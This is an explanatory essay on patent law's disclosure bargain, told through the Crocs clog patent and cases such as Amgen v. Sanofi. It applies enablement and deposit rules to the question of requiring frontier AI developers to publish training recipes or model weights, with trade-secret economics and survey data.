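# Patent Disclosure as the Price of Exclusive Rights, and What It Suggests for Rules on Opening Frontier AI Models

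## What does society get, and give, when it grants a patent?

A patent is a right to stop other people from making, using or selling an invention. A government grants it for a limited time, usually 20 years from the application date, and in return the inventor publishes how the invention works. Lawyers call this exchange the patent bargain. The bargain has two well-known exceptions. Under a compulsory licence, a government or court can let others use a protected invention without the owner's consent, usually for payment. Under a secrecy order, issued on national security grounds, a government forbids an applicant to disclose an invention.

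A similar trade could in principle apply to artificial intelligence. Many developers of frontier models, the general-purpose AI models that are among the most capable available, keep how their models work secret. A government that wanted these models opened would have to decide what to offer in exchange, and patent law is the longest-running attempt at that kind of deal.

### One clog, from filing to expiry

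The foam clog that Crocs sells is a useful example because the invention is simple and its patent has run its full term. *Breathable Footwear Pieces* (Seamans, 2006) describes a shoe with a one-piece foam base and a separate foam strap, joined by a rivet on each side. The strap swings forward over the top of the shoe or back behind the heel. Its foam rubs directly against the foam of the base, and the friction keeps the strap from dropping when it is between those two positions.

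A patent document has two main parts, the specification and the claims. The specification must describe the invention and how to make and use it, in enough detail for a skilled reader to reproduce it. Lawyers call this requirement enablement. Seamans supplied twelve sheets of drawings and the steps for assembly: mould both pieces, punch the holes, line them up, push one half of the rivet through and fit the other half to it. The claims are the numbered sentences at the end that define what other people may not make. Seamans's patent has two claims, and both require the strap to be "in direct contact" with the base.

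| Date | Event | What a rival could do |
|---|---|---|
| 23 May 2003 | Two provisional applications, which fix an early date | Read nothing |
| 23 June 2003 | Full application | Read nothing |
| 25 November 2004 | The Patent Office publishes the application | Read everything, and copy at the risk of a later patent |
| 7 February 2006 | The Patent Office grants the patent | Read everything, and copy nothing within the claims |
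| 3 November 2023 | The term ends | Read everything and copy it |

Under *35 USC 122*, the U.S. Patent Office (USPTO) keeps an application confidential until 18 months after the earliest filing date, then publishes it promptly. For the clog, the 18 months ran from the filing of the provisional applications. The USPTO introduced the rule under a 1999 Act. The regulation, as FindLaw prints it, exempts applications under a secrecy order and those whose applicants filed a nonpublication request.

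The inventor discloses the invention before receiving the patent. For more than fourteen months, anyone could read Seamans's specification while Crocs had no patent to enforce. If the examiner had refused the application, the description would have stayed public and Crocs would have got nothing in return.

The section of the U.S. Code headed *Contents and term of patent; provisional rights* sets a patent's term at 20 years from the filing of the application, and the Patent Office added 133 days to the Crocs patent. Owners must pay renewal fees to keep a patent in force, the last due eleven and a half years after the grant, according to Justia's *Duration of Patent Protection Under Federal Law*. Crocs evidently paid them, since its patent was still blocking shoe imports in 2022.

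Crocs held a patent on its clogs but took years to enforce it against imports. In 2006 it complained to the U.S. International Trade Commission, a federal agency that can bar infringing imports. The commission's *Notice of the Issuance of an Advisory Opinion* (2022) recounts the case. In 2008 the commissioners found the patent invalid because the invention was obvious. An existing shoe, the Aqua Clog, already had the base, and they thought earlier designs supplied the strap. Judge Rader (2010), in *Crocs, Inc. v. International Trade Commission*, reversed that finding for the appeals court, holding that the earlier designs did not contain every element of the claims. In July 2011, after five years of the patent's term had passed, the commissioners finally issued a general exclusion order, which bars infringing clogs regardless of who imports them.

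### Two reasons for granting the right

One justification for patents is that they reward inventing. Developing a new product costs much more than copying it. If copyists can sell the product from the first day for little more than the cost of materials, the inventor may never recover the development costs, which may discourage others from inventing. A patent lets its owner charge more for a limited period. In exchange for the invention, society accepts those higher prices and goes without the competitors and improvements that the owner keeps off the market.

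The other justification for patents is that they reward disclosure. An inventor who can hide a useful method has a strong reason to do so. Other people then waste effort rediscovering it, or nobody does and it is lost when the firm closes. A patent lets the inventor publish the method and still exclude others from using it. American judges often repeat this justification. *The Second Patent Bargain* (Morten, 2026) collects the Supreme Court's statements of it, including a 1974 opinion that called disclosure "the quid pro quo of the right to exclude".

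Rewarding disclosure seems to explain rather little about the strap patent. Anybody who bought a pair of clogs could see how the strap worked, so Crocs could not have sold the shoe without revealing it. The general objection is that inventors patent what they cannot hide and hide the rest, so the public gives exclusive rights in exchange for information it would have received anyway. *Contextualizing Patent Disclosure* (Chien, 2016) treats this as one of the main problems with defending patents by their disclosures. The objection is weaker for methods that stay inside a factory, because a buyer can take the product apart and still not learn how it was made.

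Counting inventions does not easily settle the matter either. The economists Jeffrey Furman, Markus Nagler and Martin Watzinger point out in a Cato Institute research brief that the law grants exclusivity only together with disclosure, so an ordinary comparison cannot show which of the two had the effect.

Applicants file early, often before they have a finished product, and disclose what they know at the time. Morten objects that the public doesn't get what they learn later, even when a patent is extended. American law lets owners of some patents, mostly on drugs, add up to five years to the term to make up for time spent waiting for regulators, and he says they disclose essentially nothing new in return. He cites an extension on a group of Gilead's HIV drugs, from 2022 to 2025, worth an estimated $10 billion to the company. Morten is not neutral, since he petitioned the Patent Office to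 refuse that extension. But his point applies beyond Gilead, because a government can extend exclusivity without asking for more information. He wants the government to ask for the safety and effectiveness data that drug companies have already given the regulator.

### Who uses the disclosure

Competitors read the clog's patent closely. Triple T Trading, a company in Washington State, wanted to import very similar clogs while the exclusion order was in force. On one model it fixed a permanent plastic washer between the strap and the base, and on another it ran a fleece lining between them. In *Certain Foam Footwear* (2022), the U.S. International Trade Commission examined a sample pair of each. Nobody disputed the test for infringement, which was whether the strap touched the base at the point of connection. Neither strap did, so both shoes could be imported about nineteen months before the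 patent expired. Another importer had won the same ruling for its own washers a year earlier.

This is called designing around a patent, and patent lawyers generally count it as a benefit of the system. A rival can read the claims to see what the patent covers, then find another route. The result is sometimes a better product and sometimes only a minor change, such as a washer. Even a minor change gives buyers a second seller, and it makes the owner's exclusivity narrower than the word "monopoly" suggests.

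Researchers and engineers who want to build on an invention need the specification more than the claims. Seamans's has a fair amount for them, and most of it concerns foam. The shoe springs out larger when the mould opens and then shrinks as it cools. Multiply the expansion by the contraction and the result is what he calls the final growth value, the size of the finished shoe relative to the mould:

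final growth value = expansion × contraction ≈ 2.5 × 0.6 ≈ 1.5

He recommends about 1.51, so a clog 30 centimetres long would come from a mould a little under 20. Earlier manufacturers, he reports, had used four moulds to make six sizes by varying the amount of resin and the form on which the shoe cooled, and their sizes were unreliable. He kept those things fixed and changed the mould. He also found that, with the same mixture, a green shoe ends up noticeably smaller than a khaki one, so he set green at about 1.515 and khaki at about 1.505. No customer could learn any of this by looking at a clog. Neither of the two claims covers it, although Crocs had a related application on manufacturing methods that might have.

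Finally, a patent's instructions become available for everyone to use once it expires. Since November 2023, as far as this patent is concerned, anyone may follow Seamans's instructions to make a clog whose strap rubs directly on its base. But owners often hold other rights in the same product. Crocs has also pursued lookalike clogs under trade dress, a branch of trademark law that protects a product's distinctive appearance and has no fixed end date. In Bloomberg Government's *Crocs Aims to Flip ITC Ruling, Widen IP Reach at Federal Circuit*, the lawyer Alan Behr accused the company of trying to make permanent what the law meant to be temporary.

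### From the machine to the page

Patents existed before written specifications. The word "patent" comes from the Latin for "to lay open", and the earliest patents were open letters in which a ruler publicly granted somebody a rank or a privilege. Venice, as Chien tells it, gave patents for ingenious new devices once the maker had them working, and early British patents extended only to "manufactures", so inventors disclosed their inventions by producing them. The legal historian Oren Bracha, cited by Morten, traces the idea of trading exclusive rights for a useful description to England in the 1770s. The United States has required a description that enables others to make the invention since its first Patent Act, in 1790. Early American examiners could also ask for a small model of the machine, and inventors supplied one for about half of the patents issued. This practice had ended by 1880,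 largely because an office with thousands of applications could review paper faster than models. Today an inventor can obtain a patent without building the invention.

### Weights, hosting and secrets

Releasing an AI model is closer to the Venetian practice. A model of the kind behind ChatGPT consists mainly of a very large collection of numbers, called the model weights. To set them, a training program gives the model examples, measures how far its output is from the desired one, adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this an enormous number of times. The finished weights are stored as files, and anyone with those files, suitable software and enough computing power can use the model without knowing how it was made.

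Developers offer models in two main ways. They can host a model on machines they control and let users reach it over the internet, which allows them to charge for each request, refuse some requests, and change or withdraw the model. They can also release an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download, run and modify, as Meta did with its Llama models. The word "open" can mislead, since a developer may publish the weights but keep the training data and code private. People who download such a model can use it, but they don't have all the information needed to make it. Readers of Seamans's patent had much, if not all, of the information needed to make the invention, but no right to make it.

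A hosted model's weights are mostly a trade secret, which is valuable information that the law protects only while its owner keeps it secret. The owner has no duty to publish, and the protection has no set end, but it is weaker than a patent. Crocs, for example, never sought a patent on the formula for Croslite, the foam in its shoes, and relied on confidentiality agreements with employees and processors. A rival chemist who arrived at the same formula independently could use it, whereas a rival who independently thought of the strap would still have infringed, because a patent binds even people who have never heard of it.

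Patents and open weights are hard to compare because disclosure affects them differently. When the Patent Office published Seamans's application, Crocs gave up its moulding secrets but kept its claim on the strap. Morten quotes the legal scholar Rebecca Eisenberg, who calls a patent an "exclusionary right that survives public disclosure". Disclosure ends a trade secret, however, and a developer that posts its weights gives every downloader a working copy. The developer can attach licence terms and may hold patents on some of its methods, but it cannot recall the files, and it can enforce a licence only against people it can find and sue. Release therefore usually ends its exclusivity. A government that required open weights would be asking for more than patent law asks of an inventor, because it would want the working model, as well as or instead of a description, from a company whose exclusivity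 it did not grant. It is unclear what the government could offer in return that would still be valuable after the release.

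## How much must an inventor reveal, and what would the same test ask of a trained model?

Seamans told readers a good deal about foam that his claims did not cover. American law sets the minimum disclosure in one sentence of the U.S. Code's *Specification* section. The description must be "in such full, clear, concise, and exact terms" that a skilled reader could follow it, and inventors must also give the best way they know of carrying out the invention. Courts have found three duties in that sentence, which lawyers call enablement, written description and best mode.

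### Enablement, description and best mode

Enablement has to cover everything in the claims. The inventor can rely on what skilled readers already know and leave them some experimenting to do, but not an undue amount. *The Enablement Requirement* (2013), a chapter of the USPTO's manual for examiners, lists eight factors for deciding how much experimentation is too much. They come from *In re Wands*, a 1988 appeal:

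- the breadth of the claims
- the nature of the invention
- the state of the prior art, meaning what was already public
- the level of ordinary skill in the field
- how predictable the field is
- how much direction the inventor gives
- whether there are working examples
- how much experimentation a reader would need

Examiners must weigh all the evidence and cannot refuse an application on one factor alone. The applicants in *Wands* had invented a test for hepatitis B that used antibodies. Anyone repeating their work would have to make a batch of cells and screen them for ones that produced a suitable antibody, and the Patent Office thought this was too much to ask. The appeals court disagreed because researchers in the field routinely screened cells, the methods were well known, and the applicants had carried out the whole procedure three times and got at least one suitable antibody each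 time.

Patent law sets no fixed limit on the hours a skilled programmer may need to write a program from a patent's specification. In one case, a court accepted a specification from which a skilled programmer could write the program in four hours. In another, the judges called one to two person-years of programming "a clearly unreasonable requirement".

A specification can be enabling even if nobody has built the invention. Gordon Gould applied for a patent on a light amplifier, an early form of laser, before anyone had made one, and a court later held that this alone was not grounds to refuse him. Applicants may also include examples they have never carried out, provided they don't describe them in the past tense.

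The written description requirement exists, according to the USPTO, to show skilled readers that the applicant possessed the invention on the day of filing. It overlaps much with enablement, and the drug company Ariad argued that it was not a separate requirement. The Federal Circuit, the appeals court for patent cases, reheard Ariad's case with all its judges and ruled in 2010 that the two requirements are separate. Suppose a chemist describes one compound so well that any reader could make a close relative of it by the same steps. The specification enables the relative, but because the chemist never mentioned it, the chemist cannot later claim to have invented it that day.

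The best mode requirement is meant to stop inventors from publishing their second-best version and keeping the best for themselves. *The Best Mode Requirement* (2017), another chapter of the USPTO's manual, gives the example of laser inventors who left out the details of their preferred brazing method. Readers could not have found those details elsewhere, and published advice on the brazing material contradicted the inventors' method.

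Until 2011, a patent owner could lose the patent over an omission like that. The America Invents Act of that year kept the duty to disclose the best mode, but courts can no longer hold a claim invalid or unenforceable because the inventor withheld it. Examiners can still object, but they would need evidence of what the inventor was thinking, and the manual calls a proper objection "extremely rare". *The Pseudo-Elimination of Best Mode*, a law review essay on the change, cites a count of only six decisions between 1981 and 2009 in which the Patent Office's appeal board addressed such an objection.

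Congress made this rather strange compromise mainly because commentators had complained that the rule trapped foreign inventors, most of whose home countries had no such rule. The essay predicted that American lawyers would keep disclosing best modes out of habit while foreign lawyers stopped. An owner who holds back the best version can try to patent it later as an improvement, or keep it as a trade secret. If it stays secret, rivals must still work it out for themselves after the patent expires.

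### The more one claims

How much an inventor must teach depends on how much they claim. Samuel Morse's telegraph patent had eight claims, and in *O'Reilly v. Morse* (1854) the Supreme Court upheld the seven that covered the equipment he had designed. In the eighth, Morse claimed the use of electric current, "however developed", to print characters at any distance, with any machinery. The judges found this too broad because he had described only one way of telegraphing but was claiming all of them. They reasoned that if this were allowed, he could have announced that the thing was possible without including a specification.

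The same reasoning helped Thomas Edison in 1895. William Sawyer and Albon Man had made a lamp with a conductor of carbonised paper, and they claimed every "fibrous or textile material". Edison's lamp used bamboo, so they said it infringed. But most fibrous materials don't work in a lamp, and Edison had sent men around the world for specimens before he found one that did. The claim might have survived if Sawyer and Man had identified some quality that made fibrous materials suitable.

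In *Amgen Inc. et al. v. Sanofi et al* (2023), the Supreme Court applied both precedents to cholesterol drugs. A protein called PCSK9 breaks down the receptors that clear LDL cholesterol from the blood. Amgen and Sanofi each developed an antibody that binds to PCSK9 and blocks it, and each patented its own antibody by its amino acid sequence. In 2014 Amgen obtained two further patents, which claimed every antibody that binds to a particular region of PCSK9 and blocks the protein. Amgen sued Sanofi for infringing these two patents.

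Amgen had given the sequences of 26 such antibodies, from a class the trial court put at "at least millions of candidates". For the rest, it offered two methods. Under its "roadmap", scientists would generate a range of antibodies, then test which ones bound to PCSK9, which of those bound in the right place, and which of those blocked PCSK9. Under "conservative substitution", they would swap some amino acids in a working antibody for similar ones and test the result. Scientists cannot always predict what changing even one amino acid will do. The justices unanimously called the methods "little more than two research assignments" and held the claims invalid.

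Justice Gorsuch borrowed an analogy from a group of law professors, involving a combination lock with 100 tumblers and 20 positions on each. The lock has 20¹⁰⁰ possible combinations, or roughly a 1 followed by 130 zeros. An inventor finds 26 that open it, claims every other combination that would, and advises the public to try combinations at random and write down the ones that work.

The Supreme Court did not decide the case on the numbers alone. It agreed with Amgen that enablement does not depend on how long it would take to make every member of a class. A few examples can be enough if the inventor also identifies a general quality that readers can use to tell which other members will work. A patent can also leave some adjustment to the reader. In the 1840s the Court upheld a patent on mixing coal dust into brick clay, although brickmakers would occasionally have to vary the proportions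 for an unusual clay. Amgen warned that a ruling against it could destroy the incentive for breakthrough inventions, and the justices answered that this balance was for Congress to strike. Amgen's earlier patent on its own antibody was not in dispute.

The decision applies well beyond drugs. The USPTO's *Guidelines for Assessing Enablement in Utility Applications and Patents* (2024) tell examiners to keep using the Wands factors in every technology. In one case they discuss, an applicant claimed software for "telepathic communication" and lost. The claim had 47 "or" clauses and potentially covered more than 140 trillion versions. AI developers would face the same problem if they claimed models by what the models can do. A claim to any neural network that writes working software on request would closely resemble Morse's eighth claim.

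### Depositing a sample

A written description is sometimes not enough to let others reproduce an invention. An inventor who finds a useful microbe in soil, for example, cannot tell readers how to find the same one again. In *In re Argoudelis* (1970), the applicants had used a specific microorganism to make two new antibiotics. The court let them fill the gap by placing the organism in a public depository, while the specification explained how to use it.

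Applicants who wanted patents in several countries then might have to deposit the same microbe in each one. Under the Budapest Treaty of 1977, member countries that allow or require deposits must recognise a single deposit at any approved collection, wherever it is. The collection checks that the sample is alive, keeps it for at least 30 years and supplies it to people who are entitled to it under the relevant patent law. In the United States, an applicant can make the deposit after filing, as long as it is made before the patent issues. The U.S. Code still allows the Patent Office's director to demand a model of a machine or specimens of a substance.

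A deposit enables little more than the thing deposited. In *Ex parte Jackson* (1982), the applicants found three strains of a new species, deposited all three, and claimed a process that used any member of the species. The Patent Office's appeal board held that their description would not let a skilled reader obtain the other members.

An inventor who can describe well enough how to make a biological material may not need to deposit a sample. In *Amgen v. Chugai* (1991), a dispute about best mode, Amgen had made its cells by inserting genetic material into cells that anyone could get. No scientist could have duplicated the resulting cells exactly, but the appeals court said that an adequate description was enough and that exact duplication was unnecessary.

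### How patent offices treat machine learning

Machine learning causes a similar difficulty because much of a system's behaviour comes from its training data instead of being written out line by line by a developer. The best-known European decision on this is T 0161/18, which a Board of Appeal of the European Patent Office (EPO) issued in 2020. The applicant had a method for calculating how much blood the heart pumps, which used a neural network to convert a blood pressure curve measured at an outlying part of the body into the equivalent pressure in the aorta. The applicant said only that the training data should cover patients of different ages, sexes, builds and states of health. The board held that this was insufficient because the applicant had neither explained which input data were suitable nor supplied a single suitable dataset, so a skilled reader could not repeat the training.

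Since 2024, the EPO's examination guidelines have required applicants to disclose any training-data characteristics needed to reproduce the technical effect, unless a skilled reader could work them out without undue burden. The EPO does not usually require the dataset itself.

The Japan Patent Office publishes worked examples for the same purpose. In one, an imaginary applicant claims a system that estimates how sweet a vegetable is from a photograph of the person who grew it. The application fails because it offers no evidence that growers' faces are related to sweetness, and no skilled reader would assume they are.

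American guidance on software is older and more general. The USPTO tells examiners to challenge a specification that leaves out the steps or algorithm by which the computer produces the claimed result. If the applicant supplies only a flowchart, the more complex the functions are, the more reasonable the challenge is. The main American developments of 2025 were about whether machine-learning methods are eligible for patents at all. In *Ex parte Desjardins*, a panel that included the USPTO's director revived an application for a method of training a model on new tasks while preserving its performance on earlier ones. The panel added that examiners should concentrate on the traditional tests, including the disclosure rules of section 112, to keep patents within their proper scope. If examiners follow that advice, applicants may have to explain more about how they train their models.

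### One model, opened three ways

Nobody has tried to describe a whole frontier model to the patent standard, as far as is publicly known, so a hypothetical one will have to do. Suppose it has 1 trillion weights and its developer trained it on 20 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A common rule of thumb allows six calculations per weight for each token:

6 × 10¹² weights × (2 × 10¹³) tokens = 1.2 × 10²⁶ calculations

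Suppose also that a specialised chip sustains 5 × 10¹⁴ calculations a second and rents for $2 an hour. Training then takes about 67 million chip-hours and costs about $133 million. It would take nine months on 10,000 chips and about 950 years on a single eight-chip machine. These round figures leave out failed runs and the smaller experiments that come first.

Running the finished model is much cheaper. At one byte per weight, the file is 1 terabyte, which fits in the memory of two machines with eight 80-gigabyte chips each. At the same price, the two machines cost $32 an hour.

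| What the developer publishes | A reader with two rented machines | A reader with 10,000 chips |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture only: the layers, their sizes and how they connect | Can study the design and train a far smaller model | Can start a research programme to find data and settings that work |
| Full training recipe, with the data | Can inspect the data and try the methods on small models | Can train an equivalent model, change any step, and apply the lessons to a successor |
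| Weights | Can run the model and adjust it with modest further training | Can serve it to many customers, train it further, or train another model on its outputs (distillation) |

A network with the right architecture but no training produces gibberish, so a developer who claimed the trained model and published only the architecture would almost certainly fail the enablement test. A similar case is *In re Brandstadter* (1973), in which the applicants described a message-switching computer with labelled boxes but supplied no program or flowchart. Their experts swore that a skilled person could program it, but did not say how many programmers it would take or how long. For a frontier model, finding the data and settings would surely take more than one or two person-years. A developer who claimed only the architecture would be much more likely to pass, because readers could build that from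 the description.

The full recipe would probably pass the test. It would need to cover the data or an exact way of assembling it, the training program, the settings, and the later rounds of training that turn a predictor of text into a useful assistant. A specification can leave out what is well known in the field, but a technique that several leading developers use and none has published does not count as well known, so the recipe would have to explain it. Two runs of the same recipe seldom produce identical weights, since training starts from random numbers and tiny differences in the arithmetic build up. By analogy with the *Chugai* cells, a recipe that produces an equivalent model ought to be enough.

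The $133 million would probably not count against the recipe either. None of the eight Wands factors is about money, and in the programming cases the courts measured skilled labour. Following clear instructions on a very expensive machine is not experimentation. If a method needs apparatus that is not readily available, the inventor has to describe it but does not have to provide it. A developer could therefore satisfy the patent standard with a document that only a few organisations could afford to follow.

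Depositing the weights would make expense much less of a problem, because copying the file copies the model, much as growing a microbe makes more of it. With suitable software and some instructions, the deposit would let readers make and use that one model, but they would learn much less about how to make a different one. Researchers can read the architecture from the file and study what happens inside the network, but they cannot reliably recover the training data or the failed experiments from the weights. Going by *Jackson*, depositing one model would not support a claim to a family of models.

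The recipe and the working artefact are therefore useful to different people. A hospital or small company that wants to use the model would much rather have the weights. A rival developer with its own chips might well prefer the recipe, which it could improve on. Patent law requires the recipe, except in the special case of deposits.

### Saying as little as possible

All of this assumes full and honest specifications, which patent drafters have good reasons not to write. Chien quotes a patent that describes a slice of bread as "a first bread layer having a first perimeter surface". She reports that technical staff routinely rank patents below publications and conversations with customers and suppliers as a source of technical information. Morten warns that the information in patents may be incomplete, incorrect or even fraudulent. The rules tolerate some incompleteness, since according to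 the USPTO a specification need not be detailed enough to run a production line from.

A specification that reveals little supports only a narrow claim, and owners who claim more can lose in court, as Amgen did. But somebody has to bring the challenge. Examiners work mainly from documents and do not repeat the experiments. Amgen's opponent was a large drug company, and almost five years passed between the grant of Amgen's 2014 patents and the trial court's judgment against the disputed claims. Chien thinks, however, that chemistry and drug patents teach relatively well, partly because of their content and partly because readers can search for and find them.

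A developer could easily leave something out of the recipe for a frontier model. If it omitted one step that filters the training data, a rival could spend $133 million following the instructions, end up with a somewhat worse model, and be unable to tell whether the cause was a missing step, its own mistake or bad luck. Few regulators would pay for a training run to find out. American patent law offers little guidance on punishing the omission, since the missing step would probably fall under the best mode requirement.

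Weights are easier to check. An inspector could run the deposited file and compare its answers with those of the developer's commercial hosted model on the same questions. This would probably reveal whether the developer had deposited an older or weaker version, although the filters and other software around a hosted model would complicate the comparison.

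## When does secrecy beat a patent, and why do AI developers choose it?

An inventor can avoid these disclosure rules by not applying for a patent. Whether that is sensible depends mainly on how long the invention will stay valuable, how long it can stay secret, and how much protection a patent would give.

### A rough calculation

The following model is an illustration with invented numbers. An invention earns profit at a rate of p a year for as long as its owner has it alone. The other quantities are:

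- r, the discount rate, because money next year is worth less than money today
- d, the rate at which the product becomes obsolete (at d = 1 it lasts a year on average, and at d = 0 it lasts for ever)
- L, the rate at which the secret leaks (at L = 0.2 it keeps for five years on average, and then the profit stops)
- T, the length of the patent in years
- a, the share of the profit that a patent preserves after some rivals have designed around it and others have infringed it without getting caught

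value of secrecy = p / (r + d + L)

value of a patent = a × p × (1 − e^(−(r+d)T)) / (r + d)

The first formula adds up the rates at which the income fades. The second has no leak rate because a patent owner has already published, but the owner collects only the share a, and only until year T. The table uses r = 0.1, L = 0.2 and T = 20, and gives values in years of profit.

| Rate of obsolescence | Secrecy | A perfect patent (a = 1) | The patent wins if a exceeds |
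|---|---|---|---|
| d = 0 | 3.33 | 8.65 | 0.39 |
| d = 0.2 | 2.00 | 3.33 | 0.60 |
| d = 1 | 0.77 | 0.91 | 0.85 |

If the product never becomes obsolete, the risk of a leak triples the rate at which the income fades, from 0.1 to 0.3. The owner would do better with even a fairly weak patent. If the product lasts about a year, the same risk only raises the rate from 1.1 to 1.3, so avoiding it isn't worth giving up much profit.

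Lengthening the patent does not help much either. At d = 1, a two-year patent is worth 89% as much as a 20-year one. The formula also overstates the patent's value by assuming that it starts at once. The Patent Office took about two years and seven months to grant the clog patent after the full application, and by then a product with d = 1 would have earned about 94% of its expected value. Sidney Wright, a law student writing for the Berkeley Technology Law Journal, likewise complains that the patent process often outlasts the commercial life of AI technology.

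Secrecy can also be the better choice for a long-lived product if the secret is unlikely to leak. With d = 0, a secret with less than about a 1.6% chance of leaking each year is worth more than even a perfect patent, because it may still earn money long after the patent would have expired.

The result for short-lived products depends on the assumption that a patent loses a fixed share of the profit from the first day. Losses might instead build up as rivals imitate the product. *Little patents and big secrets* (Anton and Yao, 2004) cites a 1981 study in which rivals had imitated 60% of the patented successes within four years, a rate of about 0.23 a year. If imitation at that rate ends the patent's profit, just as a leak ends the secret's, secrecy is slightly ahead of the patent at both d = 0 (3.33 against 3.03) and d = 1 (0.77 against 0.75), and product life hardly matters.

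For AI, the fixed share is probably closer to the truth. After *Amgen*, a developer's patent claims will tend to be narrow, and competitors can start designing around them as soon as they read the patent. Anton and Yao add that infringement is especially hard to detect when the invention is a process. A company that copied a patented training method would use it inside its own data centres.

### Buying disclosure

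Economists call the disclosure justification for patents the contract theory. *The contract theory of patents* (Denicolò and Franzoni, 2003) separates this justification from the need to reward invention by assuming that all inventions happen by luck. In that case nobody needs encouragement to invent, so the only reason to grant a patent is to get the inventor to publish.

They find that disclosure is worth granting a patent for when the inventor is just undecided between a patent and secrecy. But every patent has the same term, so inventors whose products are easy to copy, as the clog's strap was, get much more protection than they would have settled for. The best term is a compromise, long enough to persuade more inventors to disclose but short enough to limit this excess protection. They also find that society gains less from disclosure when competition in the product market is intense,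 in which case fewer inventions should get patents.

The government's main tool in this theory is the length of the patent, but in the calculation above, a longer patent makes almost no difference for a product that is obsolete within a year or so. To persuade AI developers to disclose, a government would have to offer stronger protection during that year, or something other than a patent.

Secrecy has a social cost that the calculation leaves out, because rivals may spend money rediscovering what the owner already knows. Denicolò and Franzoni (2008) point out in *Innovation, Duplication, and the Contract Theory of Patents* that the owner could prevent this by licensing the secret to them. If owners did this routinely and kept the savings, secrets could reward invention more efficiently than patents. But the evidence suggests that firms license few trade secrets, and Denicolò and Franzoni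 take this as a hint in favour of patents. Selling access to a hosted model doesn't prevent this duplication, since competitors still have to work out the training methods for themselves.

### Patenting a little and hiding the rest

Inventors can reveal part of an invention and keep the rest secret. In Anton and Yao's model, a firm finds a cheaper way to make something and decides whether to patent it and how much of it to reveal. Before the two compete, a single rival sees what the firm has revealed and either copies it, at the risk of paying damages, or keeps using the old method.

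Suppose the old method costs $10 a unit, and a rival that copies the patented method has a 50% chance of being found to infringe and having to pay 10% of its sales in damages. The rival then expects to pay 5% of its sales. Copying isn't worth the risk if the patent reveals how to make the product for $9.80, but if it reveals how to make it for $7, the rival will copy and treat the damages as a kind of licence fee.

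Disclosure can still benefit a firm, because a rival that believes the firm has very low costs will produce less. Anton and Yao suggest this may be partly why Ford disclosed so much about its moving assembly line. The firm therefore has to convince the rival that its costs are low without revealing enough for the rival to catch up. In their results, firms patent and fully disclose small inventions, and nobody copies them. Firms protect larger inventions partly by patent and partly by secrecy, and the rival copies the published part. When legal protection is weak, firms don't patent the largest inventions and rely mainly on secrecy.

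This result is discouraging for anyone hoping that patents will lead developers to disclose their most important AI advances. However, it comes from a model with two firms in which the rival does no research. Leading AI developers have several competitors doing research, who may discover a secret independently even if nobody leaks it. In *Disclosure, Patenting, and Trade Secrecy*, Boot and Vladimirov (2024) are more positive about what disclosure does for firms. They argue that patenting improvements to an established technology helps firms cooperate on it and raises their profits, although the firms then invest less in disruptive technologies.

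### How firms rank patents and secrets

Surveys of American companies mostly agree with the theory. The National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics (NCSES), a federal agency, asked companies that perform or fund research and development how important each kind of protection was to them in 2022. These are the percentages answering "very important" in NCSES's *Importance of types of intellectual property protections*:

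| Industry | Trade secrets | Utility patents (patents on inventions) |
|---|---|---|
| All companies with R&D | 45.5 | 28.1 |
| Pharmaceuticals and medicines | 64.7 | 59.2 |
| Software publishers | 45.0 | 16.2 |
| Data processing and hosting | 47.8 | 25.0 |
| Finance and insurance | 80.4 | 5.9 |
| Agricultural machinery | 31.3 | 50.0 |

Even drug companies, often described as the industry that most needs patents, slightly prefer trade secrets. Makers of agricultural machinery are one of the few groups that prefer patents. This makes some sense because anyone can buy a tractor and take it apart, but the group is small, so the result may not be reliable.

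NCSES's *Importance of intellectual property protection, by type* reports an earlier survey of companies of every kind, including those that do no research. In 2018, only 10.2% rated nondisclosure agreements very important, compared with 8.6% for trade secrets and 3.3% for utility patents.

Mezzanotti and Simcoe (2025), in *Innovation, Patenting and Appropriability*, used Census Bureau surveys from 2008 to 2015 and also found that more firms rated trade secrets important than patents. Among information technology firms, 38% considered trade secrets at least somewhat important, and 15% said the same of patents. They describe their findings as broadly consistent with the two best-known older surveys, published in 1987 and 2000, which questioned research managers.

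Patents still matter. Mezzanotti and Simcoe found that the 1.4% of firms that obtain them do 87% of private research and development. Firms that value one kind of protection also tend to value the others, so most of them probably patent some things and keep others secret rather than choosing one method for the whole business. The Census surveys left out lead time, the advantage of being first, which may matter more than either patents or secrecy in a fast-moving industry.

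There is some evidence on the other side. In *Disclosing patents' secrets*, Graham and Hegde found that, among 1.8 million successful American applications filed between 1996 and 2005, applicants shifted towards disclosing before the grant once the 18-month publication rule took effect. But these applicants had all chosen to seek a patent, so the finding is weak evidence about inventors who never applied.

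### What AI developers patent, and what they keep

OpenAI filed 27 U.S. patent applications in 2025 and Anthropic filed 7, according to *AI Patents Break 100,000 Grants Milestone* (2026), an annual count by the patent data company IFI CLAIMS. Google filed 671 and Microsoft 585 on AI alone. IFI CLAIMS found no AI patents or applications from xAI, and none held by the Chinese developer DeepSeek. These counts can't include applications that the Patent Office was still keeping confidential, so the real numbers may be somewhat higher.

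Owning many patents is not a sign that a company has a leading model. The largest owner of generative AI patents is SoftBank, a Japanese investment and telecoms group, with nearly 3,000 patent families (sets of applications for the same invention in different countries), according to the law firm Finnegan. Virtually all of SoftBank's families appeared in 2025.

A company can hold many patents without being open. Google patents a lot and still does not release the weights of its Gemini models. Companies also hold patents for reasons that have little to do with selling the invention. The National Science Board's *Intellectual Property Measures in Context* (2026) lists several, including blocking rivals, gaining leverage in negotiations, and impressing investors.

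It is harder to measure what developers keep secret, since, as a lawyer quoted by Finnegan notes, there will never be a report counting the people who chose a trade secret. OpenAI left the model's size, hardware, training data and training method out of its 2023 technical report on GPT-4, citing both competition and safety. *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes trade secrets as the default protection for algorithms and source code, partly because patents and copyright protect them poorly. Wright reports that courts increasingly refuse patents that merely apply machine learning to a familiar process, and expect an improvement in how the AI itself works.

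Part of a frontier developer's exclusivity comes from the cost of computing power rather than from patents or secrets. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion. Since few competitors could afford to follow a training recipe, a developer might lose less by publishing one than the calculation suggests, although those few are the competitors it worries about most.

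### How the secrets get out

The leak rate in the calculation covers several things, including theft of the weights. Anthropic delayed training a new base model for more than a month while it strengthened its defences against such theft, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026), which reports on the company's share prospectus.

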